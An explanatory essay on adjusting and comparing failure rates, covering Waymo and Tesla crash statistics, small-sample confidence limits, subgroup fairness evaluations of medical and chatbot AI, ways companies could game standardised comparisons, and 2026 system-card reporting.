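Human drivers and robotaxi companies report very different shares of their crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. Waymo has to report even minor contact under a 2021 federal order. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile per hour.

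Waymo corrects for unreported crashes by raising the human figures. If the police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, dividing their count by 0.68 gives the true number. The correction is large, but without it Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. An older telephone survey that Goodall cites estimated that 15% of injury crashes are never reported to police, which would make the reduction about 78%. A greater worry is that reporting habits probably differ between cities, which a single national correction can't account for.

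Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for underreporting of crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, since nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. Some surely do, so those benchmarks are probably a little too low and slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, instead left minor crashes out of the automated vehicles' count. According to Carrier Management (2026), its researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged, and judged that 22% were serious enough that a driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

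Those cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. This probably understates the difference, because the researchers counted Waymo crashes that should have been reported to the police but only the human crashes that were. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. This agreement is good evidence for Waymo's result, since IIHS has no robotaxi business and classified the crashes itself.

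The results by city are less stable. IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, though the two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at their average rate, so one crash more or less would have changed the result greatly.

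The abstract of the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, calls reading every report by hand unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the reports instead. It classified 27% of the crashes that IIHS had examined as certainly or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 22%. But its answer changed in 18% of cases when Jang made small edits that should have made no difference, such as changing the operator's name. Its answers also depended on what the companies chose to include in their written descriptions. It classified 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag, although the company had recorded the deployment elsewhere on the form.

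### What Waymo doesn't adjust for

Waymo's adjustment covers place and, to some extent, type of road. It doesn't cover time of day, although people crash more often per mile late at night. The official mileage estimates are annual averages, so nobody can tell how many of the human miles in a given area were driven at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo is safer than it appears, while if they do less, the benchmark is too high and Waymo is less safe than it appears.

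The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk ones, and many of their cars lack modern safety features. Waymo defends this by saying that it measures the effect on the roads as they are now. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re does include a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage. There is no similar comparison with sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk or sober.

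Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang looked at 167 driverless crashes from several companies and found that somebody was hurt in 14% of crashes when the car was empty and 44% when it was occupied. In comparable crashes between human drivers, the figure was 66%. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply, and it suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the overall reduction, though they probably explain some.

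### Tesla's figures by type of road

Tesla's newer reports address part of the problem Goodall identified. They cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can also handle city streets but still requires an attentive driver. The 2026 dashboard gives major collisions and miles for four classes of road in North America. The collision figures cover January to October 2025. Tesla says it audited the data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, over several months.

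| | FSD: share of miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: share of miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 0.118 | 46% | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 0.144 | 10% | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 0.383 | 33% | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 0.597 | 11% | 0.999 | 0.60 |

"Manual" here means people driving Teslas with active safety features. Before adjusting for road type, FSD's collision rate is 0.39 times the manual rate. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual cars, the ratio would have been 0.52. FSD's advantage falls from 61% to 48%. This correction is much smaller than Goodall's because FSD is less confined to highways than Autopilot was. Applying the manual rates to FSD's own mix of roads gives almost the same ratio, 0.51.

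Tesla says these figures don't account for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting, or the complexity of the situation, such as merging in heavy traffic or driving through roadworks. It also says that the results are associations and don't prove that FSD caused the difference. The cars' equipment may differ too, since the FSD miles come only from cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer, while the manual group seems to include any Tesla with active safety features.

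The main difficulty is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, makes this point about Tesla's November 2025 report in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025). He mentions reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. The human then has to drive the difficult miles, leaving FSD with the easy ones. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, whereas federal rules require companies to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after it was switched off. Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data, because the impact destroyed the equipment that would have sent it.

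Koopman concludes that Tesla's report provides no useful evidence about safety, and that FSD may or may not be more dangerous than manual driving. That seems slightly too harsh on the road-class figures. For hidden differences to explain the whole remaining gap, the manual miles on each type of road would have to be about twice as risky as the FSD miles. Weather and traffic seem unlikely to make that much difference, but drivers taking over whenever a situation looks bad could account for a large part of it. Even a real advantage would come from the car and its driver together, since the driver is there to correct FSD's mistakes.

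### The trouble with the "U.S. average"

Tesla's most advertised claims instead use American vehicles in general as the comparison. In 2025 executives said that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. The company changed its method that November, and the claim became seven times safer. Reuters (2026) asked eleven traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called the result misleading marketing.

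One objection was that Tesla counted its own cars' crashes only if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but its national figure included every crash in which a vehicle had to be towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides, and the factor of ten fell to about three. He added that this doesn't mean FSD is three times safer, because the method has other flaws.

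Tesla says it chose the federal data on towed vehicles because those crashes come closest in severity to its own major collisions. But according to Reuters, the same data record whether airbags deployed, so a closer match was available.

The other main objection was that the cars differ in age. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and most manufacturers have added automatic emergency braking and similar features since the older cars were built. According to Tesla's own dashboard, older Teslas without active safety features had two to three times as many major collisions per mile as newer ones with them, on every type of road, with people driving both. Some of that gap may come from differences between the owners. Still, comparing FSD with old cars counts the benefit of these features as a benefit of FSD, even though they work just as well when it is switched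 off.

Koopman illustrates this with figures for highway driving. Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 1.5 million for the U.S. average and 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. FSD looks 5.9 times safer than the average American vehicle, but only 1.8 times safer than the manually driven Teslas.

The 1.5 million figure is itself an estimate. Federal data don't divide crashes and miles into highway and other driving the way Tesla does, so the company split the national rate in the same proportions as its own manually driven fleet. Anything unusual about where or how Tesla owners drive therefore affects the estimated national average. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions may push the average up or down, and correctly calls the comparison within its own fleet more valid. It is odd, then, that the slogan is based on the national comparison.

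The figures have had consequences outside advertising. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company presented its self-published safety figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. In the same month, two American senators raised the same objections about crash definitions and old cars in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

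The mix of roads also keeps changing. The blogger Motorhead (2026), a harsh critic of Tesla, notes in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the company's reports show the share of FSD miles driven off highways rising from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. At the 2025 collision rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's crude rate by about 7%. A critic who looked only at the crude trend could mistake that increase for worse driving, just as Tesla mistook the effect of freeways for better driving in its early reports.

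### What made adjustment possible

Adjusted comparisons exist for Waymo because it has to report its crashes, it publishes its miles, and governments already collect both for human drivers in the same places. The comparison needs all three. Cruise and Zoox also had to report their crashes, and IIHS judged 50 of Cruise's and 10 of Zoox's to be police-reportable, but only Waymo had published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Jang's study covers every company that files reports on driverless systems, but without mileage it can compare only the kinds of crash they have. It found that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, but this doesn't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

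The reports also have to contain the variable the analyst wants to adjust for. NHTSA removed the postcode from its crash form in June 2025 and restored it that September. Without locations, outsiders can't check whether a company has matched its crashes to the right part of a city. According to Koopman, Tesla has NHTSA black out relevant details in its crash reports more than any other company does.

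Companies can answer the same question differently even on a compulsory form. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who searched only for "none" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 would find 456 crashes, all but one of them Waymo's, and might conclude that other companies' driverless cars almost never crashed. Towing is also an unreliable measure of how serious a crash was. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 after which the other vehicle was. Companies tow automated cars that can't restart by themselves, even if they are barely damaged. Counting towed vehicles, as Tesla's national benchmark does, would make robotaxi crashes look more serious than they are.

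Chatbots lack more than compulsory failure reports. There is also no public record of how often human advisers make the same mistakes.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

A reader who wants to know which system is safest will find several percentages that look comparable:

| Claim | Crashes counted | Compared with | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: 82% fewer | An airbag deploys in any vehicle | All human drivers, weighted to where Waymo drives | Surface streets in five urban areas |
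| Waymo: 95% fewer | An airbag deploys in the Waymo | The same | The same, without Atlanta |
| IIHS on Waymo: 68% fewer | Police-reportable | Human drivers in the same areas | Surface streets in four cities |
| Tesla: about 85% fewer | An airbag or other restraint deploys in the Tesla | The average American vehicle | All roads |
| Tesla, adjusted for type of road: 48% fewer | The same | People driving Teslas with active safety features | All roads |

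Like standardised incidence ratios, Tesla's 85% and Waymo's 82% can't be ranked against each other, because the two companies use different human drivers as the standard and their cars drive different mixes of roads. They also define the outcome differently. Tesla counts restraints that deploy in its own car, and Waymo's closest equivalent figure is 95%. Matching the definitions therefore puts Waymo ahead, but it doesn't remove the differences in drivers and roads.

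Comparing the underlying rates doesn't solve the problem either. Off highways, FSD had 0.34 major collisions per million miles, and Waymo's cars had 0.05 airbag deployments per million miles. Tesla's rate is about seven times Waymo's, even though FSD has a human driver to help it. But Tesla's figure also counts deployments of other restraints and covers most of a continent, while Waymo's covers parts of a few cities with good weather. To adjust the rates to a common case mix, an analyst would need both companies' crashes and miles for the same types of road in the same places. Waymo publishes its miles by small map area and Tesla by class of road, so nobody outside the companies can currently make that adjustment.

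## Publish the comparison, including results for small groups

Even Waymo has driven too few miles for a separate result on deaths. A developer that compares user groups runs short of data much sooner, because it divides its failures by group and then by stratum.

### What a few hundred uses can show

Suppose reviewers read 300 conversations with one group of users and find no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, provided that failures occur independently. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

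$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a group has no recorded failures in 300 conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. For any group with no recorded failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations, which gives 10% for 30 conversations and 0.1% for 3,000. The group with no failures in 300 conversations may therefore be worse off than a group with 50 failures in 10,000, a rate of 0.5%.

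The usual formula for a margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives zero when there are no failures. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Mythos 5.1 refused none of 300 harmless prompts about elections. The card gives its refusal rate as 0% with no margin, although it gives margins for models that refused at least one prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a test without failures doesn't prove a model reliable. An upper limit would show how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

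Standardised rates have the same weakness. A stratum without failures contributes nothing to the standard-error formula for direct standardisation, so the confidence interval is too narrow. If half the weight falls on a stratum with no failures in 300 conversations, the true standardised rate could be half a percentage point higher than the estimate because of that stratum alone.

If one group asks a chatbot only about tax and another only about health, the two groups share no strata and none of their conversations are comparable. A regression might still produce an adjusted difference, but that figure would come from the model's assumptions. A report should therefore state how much of each group's exposure falls in strata that both groups share.

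### Anterior's test of its own system

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) tested software that reads a patient's records and either recommends approval or passes the request to a human reviewer. All three work for Anterior, the company that makes the software.

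The researchers compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 real requests under 27 medical guidelines. The software wrongly recommended approval in 3.2% of cases and unnecessarily passed on another 2.8%. The researchers compared these errors across groups rather than approval rates because men and women, or younger and older people, can have different medical needs.

Errors are more common under some guidelines than others, so the case mix is the mix of guidelines. The researchers fitted logistic regressions that included the guideline and one other patient characteristic, then averaged the predictions to get standardised rates. They estimated uncertainty by repeating the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the cases. The table gives differences in percentage points and summarises the adjusted results over three regressions for each comparison.

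| Comparison | Crude error rates | Crude difference (95% interval) | Size of adjusted difference | Lowest and highest adjusted limits | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8%, 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) | 0.2–0.5 | −1.1, 1.7 | About 100% |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8%, 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) | 0.2–0.3 | −1.2, 1.6 | About 100% |
| Non-white and white patients | 6.7%, 7.3% | −0.6 (−4.8 to 3.7) | 0.1–0.3 | −5.8, 5.7 | 51% |
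| Lower and higher income | 5.9%, 5.7% | +0.1 (−2.6 to 2.8) | 0.3–0.6 | −3.0, 2.7 | 88% |

Some of the adjusted differences have the opposite sign from the crude difference. The paper doesn't state which group's rate was subtracted from which to get them, so the opposite sign isn't evidence that adjustment reversed the ranking.

Selvaraj and colleagues set a *tolerance band* in advance, of 5 percentage points either way. If the whole 95% interval lies inside the band, they treat any difference as negligible. If the whole interval lies outside, they conclude that the disparity is meaningful. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. They also require at least 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

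A tolerance band is a better rule than an ordinary significance test, which a company can pass most easily by collecting little data. With a tolerance band, a company that collects too little data can't claim equal performance. But a band of 5 points is generous when the overall error rate is 6%, since one group could have an error rate of 11% and another 6% and still be within it. With a band of 2 points, the results for sex and age would have passed, but the result for income would not.

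Race was missing from 87% of the records, which left 757 white and 164 non-white patients. The unadjusted interval just fits inside the band, but a true gap of 5 points would have gone undetected about half the time. The percentages correspond to 11 errors among the non-white patients and 55 among the white patients. If there had been 10 or 13 errors among the non-white patients instead of 11, the unadjusted interval would have crossed the edge of the band. All three adjusted intervals cross it. The researchers are right to call the result for race inconclusive, although the estimated differences are as small as those for sex.

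The adjustment is based on little data. White and non-white patients both appear under 21 of the 24 guidelines, but one case from each group was enough to count as overlap, and 164 patients across 24 guidelines average only about seven per guideline.

The results also depended on how the researchers handled missing data. In the regression that adjusted for guideline and income, the racial difference was 0.1 points when they kept patients of unknown income as a separate category, and 3.9 points (interval −12.7 to 4.2) when they dropped those patients. Patients whose race is recorded may also differ from those whose race is not.

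"Non-white" also combines groups that may fare very differently, and income is measured only by type of insurance. Adding the two kinds of error together could also hide a disparity. If the software delayed more of one group's requests but wrongly approved fewer of them, the group's total error rate could look normal. Because the software is judged against the nurses' decisions, it would be counted as correct when it copied a nurse's prejudice.

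### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

Combining race with age and sex makes the groups smaller still. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. Four racial categories, four age bands and two sexes divide 5,000 cases into 32 subgroups. Eight of these have fewer than ten cases, including Hispanic women over 80, with six. Evaluators often drop such subgroups or merge them into "other".

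Structured regression estimates all the subgroups' rates together. If the model does badly for older people in general and for Hispanic people in general, those results help to estimate its error rate for older Hispanic women. Write $Z_a$ for the rate observed in subgroup $a$, $\sigma_a^2$ for the variance of that rate, and $\phi^a$ for the subgroup's characteristics. The method chooses $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ to minimise

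$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi^a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1.$$

The characteristics include race, age and sex, medical information such as earlier hospital visits, and a separate indicator for each subgroup. The last term penalises large effects. With $\lambda$ at zero, the method reproduces the observed rates, while a very large $\lambda$ gives every subgroup the same rate. The researchers choose the value in between that best predicts held-out data.

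Researchers tested structured regression by treating about 74,000 hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000. Its estimates were considerably closer to the true rates than those calculated separately for each subgroup, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should.

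The price of this accuracy is that unusual results move towards the average. A simpler method in the same study, empirical Bayes, shows the arithmetic:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a - \text{average})$$

Here $\tau$ is the typical spread of the true rates between subgroups. Suppose the average failure rate is 5%, $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, and a subgroup's observed rate is 15%. If the standard error of that observed rate is 1 point, the smoothed estimate is 13%. If the standard error is 6 points, the smoothed estimate is 6%. Most small subgroups with extreme rates probably have them largely by chance, so smoothing reduces the error on average. But if the system really does fail 15% of the time for one of these subgroups, smoothing almost removes the disparity from the report.

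Herlihy and colleagues found a similar effect when they reanalysed the 2020 speech-recognition data. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and structured regression moved both estimates towards the mean. The estimates moved further when the researchers averaged each person's results first, because the 4,282 snippets came from only 105 speakers. Treating every snippet as independent had also suggested that race and gender combined to cause extra errors beyond their separate effects, but the analysis by speaker didn't support this.

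A company should publish smoothed rates beside the raw ones, and count both users and uses. A smoothed rate near the average is weak evidence that a small group is safe.

### Subgroups that nobody listed

None of these methods can find a disparity between groups that the evaluator didn't think to compare. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for such disparities in a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They grouped images by visual features and by the model's predictions, without using patient information. On a test set of about 22,000 images, this produced 15 subgroups, which they compared with groups based on recorded information such as sex, race and the direction of the X-ray.

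| | Groups from recorded information | Discovered subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |

How common the condition was partly explains the differences in accuracy, but it can't explain the differences in sensitivity. In a subgroup with many heavy men, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Another subgroup contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that subgroup, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

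The widest gaps are somewhat circular because the method used the model's predictions to form the groups. One discovered subgroup consists largely of images that the model classified as showing an enlarged heart, so the model's sensitivity in that subgroup is bound to be high (98%) and its specificity low (2%).

The researchers couldn't explain some of the other gaps. Two subgroups with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity. The subgroups also changed when a different tool extracted the visual features. Four of the new subgroups were linked to lung disease, while none of the original ones were. Automatic discovery is therefore better for helping developers decide where to look than for ranking groups in a public report. If doctors or engineers can identify what the images in a subgroup have in common, the next report can include that subgroup as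 a named group.

### A model table

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers questions about tax. Before looking at any results, the company decides to compare users under 65 with those 65 and over. Reviewers who don't know the users' ages check a random sample of conversations, one per user, and count each conversation with a materially wrong answer as a failure. The figures in this example are invented.

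| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Age unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 10,000 | 400 | 2,100 |
| Failures | 350 | 11 | 84 |
| **Crude rate** | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Simple questions | 50 of 5,000 (1.0%) | 0 of 300 (at most about 1%) | 13 of 1,260 (1.0%) |
| Complex questions | 300 of 5,000 (6.0%) | 11 of 100 (11.0%) | 71 of 840 (8.5%) |
| **Standardised rate (95% interval)** | 3.5% (3.2–3.9%) | 5.5% (3.1–9.4%) | 4.7% (3.9–5.8%) |

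Readers also need to know how the company arrived at the standardised rates:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard | Half simple and half complex questions, the mix among all users last year |
| Adjusted for | Complexity of the question, because it affects the risk of error and the chatbot doesn't cause it |
| Deliberately left out | Length of conversation, because misunderstandings make conversations longer; spelling and phrasing, because the chatbot should cope with both |
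| Not recorded | Income, disability, first language |
| Missing data | Age unknown in 17% of conversations |
| Difference, older minus younger | 2.0 percentage points (−0.4 to 5.9) |
| Ratio, older to younger | 1.6 |

Older users have the lower crude failure rate because they ask fewer complex questions. Their standardised rate is higher, but the interval for the difference runs from slightly better service for them to much worse. With a tolerance band of 2 points, the company would have to report the result as inconclusive.

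It could then collect more data where they are most useful. If reviewers checked 1,000 complex questions from older users and the error rate stayed at 11%, the interval for the difference would narrow to between 1.0 and 3.3 points. Checking extra complex questions doesn't bias the standardised rate, because the standard fixes the weight of each stratum. The crude rate would need reweighting to match the mix of questions that older users actually ask.

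The column for unknown ages matters because the chatbot makes more errors on complex questions from these users than on those from users known to be under 65. Some people in this column may be older users who didn't give their age. If only a tenth are, the sample contains 210 more older users than the company knows about, an increase of about 50%.

### How a company could game the table

The easiest way to manipulate the comparison is to choose a standard that produces the desired result. If simple questions made up 90% of the standard, the rates would be 1.5% for younger users and 1.1% for older ones. Older users have the lower standardised rate whenever simple questions make up more than five-sixths of the standard.

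Merging strata or groups can also hide the problem. Without the division into simple and complex questions, only the crude rates remain, and they favour older users. Suppose instead that the company kept that division but combined its 400 older users with 3,600 people aged 50 to 64. If half of the questions from those aged 50 to 64 were complex, and their error rates matched those of other users under 65, the merged group's error rate on complex questions would be 6.3%. The report would no longer show the 11% rate for older users.

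A less obvious method is to adjust for a mediator, such as conversation length in this example. A company could also add variables one at a time and stop when the gap looks small, or leave out people of unknown age.

The company should publish a dated plan before anyone counts the failures. The plan should define a failure and specify the groups, strata, standard, variables, tolerance band and treatment of missing data. The company could still do other analyses, but readers would know which ones it had added later. The plan should also set a minimum sample size for each group, so that the company can't stop reviewing as soon as the results look good.

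The other rule is to publish the failures and exposure for every group in every stratum. Anyone could then apply a different standard to the tax chatbot using simple arithmetic. Anterior's paper doesn't follow this rule. It summarises the guidelines only in aggregate, to protect confidentiality, and gives no error rates by group for each guideline, so outsiders can't check how a different mix of guidelines would have changed the results.

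Neither rule is foolproof. When a company writes the plan, it may already know from internal monitoring which standard will make its results look best, and readers can't use the published counts to compare strata that the company never separated. An outside auditor with access to the individual records could test other strata and check a sample of the judgements about which answers were wrong.

### The privacy cost

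Comparing groups requires information that users may not want to give. A company that records race, disability or sexuality also creates a risk of leaks and misuse, and those most at risk are often in the groups the comparison is meant to protect. The company doesn't need this information about everyone, so it could ask a random sample of users to volunteer it, store their answers separately from their accounts and delete the answers after the analysis. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so the report should give the response rate and, if possible, the AI's failure rate for those who declined.

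Companies can also infer who belongs to which group, as OpenAI does when its software estimates whether a user is under 18. Herlihy and colleagues caution that assigning people to contested categories such as race is especially fraught when it relies on inference or proxies. Mistaken inferences can also hide disparities. Suppose the tax company's software recognised 80% of older users but wrongly labelled 2% of younger ones as older. Because the sample contains many more younger users, they would account for 100 of the 180 complex questions in the "older" group. The group's apparent error rate on these questions would fall from 11% to 8.2%, which would remove more than half of the gap.

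Anterior's researchers used only characteristics that appeared in the medical records. This avoided mislabelling people through wrong guesses but left race unknown for most patients.

Publishing data for each stratum creates another risk, because a finely divided table may have cells with only one or two people, who could be identified. Hiding those cells protects them but also hides results for small groups. A reasonable compromise would be to publish broader cells and let an auditor see the full table under a duty of confidentiality.

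### What developers published in 2026

Published results for different patient groups are uncommon even in medicine. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors and fewer than 19% with results by age.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards describing their safety tests of new models. The cards don't break down their headline failure rates by user group. Anthropic tests harmful requests in seven languages but combines the results into one rate. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of these requests without a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model). According to the card, the quality of Claude's output varies by language, so the combined rate could hide a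 high failure rate in one of them. Anthropic could publish a rate for each language without using personal data, and the rates would hardly need adjusting if the prompts are equivalent in every language.

Anthropic also publishes results on BBQ, a bias test with questions such as which of two people, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. The test measures stereotypes about the people in the questions, not how well the model serves users of different ages.

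*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends evaluating AI systems under different design decisions. This recommendation would support Anthropic's practice of testing its models with and without the system prompt of its consumer app.

In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without the prompt and 94% of the time with it. People who use Claude through another company's product may therefore get different responses. But the test is too small to compare user groups. The margin of error on the 60% figure is 14 points either way, so if half the conversations came from each of two groups, the margin on the gap between them would be about 28 points.

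OpenAI comes closer to reporting by user group. In August 2026 it published its first dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18, and the September card for GPT-6 Astra has results in six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. But these results compare two models, not teenagers with adults, and comparing the two age groups' scores directly would be misleading because the rules for teenagers are stricter. OpenAI also built these tests, like its earlier ones, from unusually difficult cases, so the scores aren't ordinary failure rates.

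The table of contents of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation", a term for fairness towards the person using the chatbot. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model produces prohibited content, using a sample that resembled real traffic and had users' identities removed. Such estimates could supply the crude rates for a comparison by age if OpenAI kept an age band with each conversation.

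OpenAI already publishes HealthBench scores with and without an adjustment for answer length. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI adjusts the scores to a standard length of 2,000 characters and publishes the size of the adjustment. The older GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment and trails it by 56.5 to 58.3 afterwards. Readers can see this reversal, and the card gives them the average answer lengths they need to check the adjustment.
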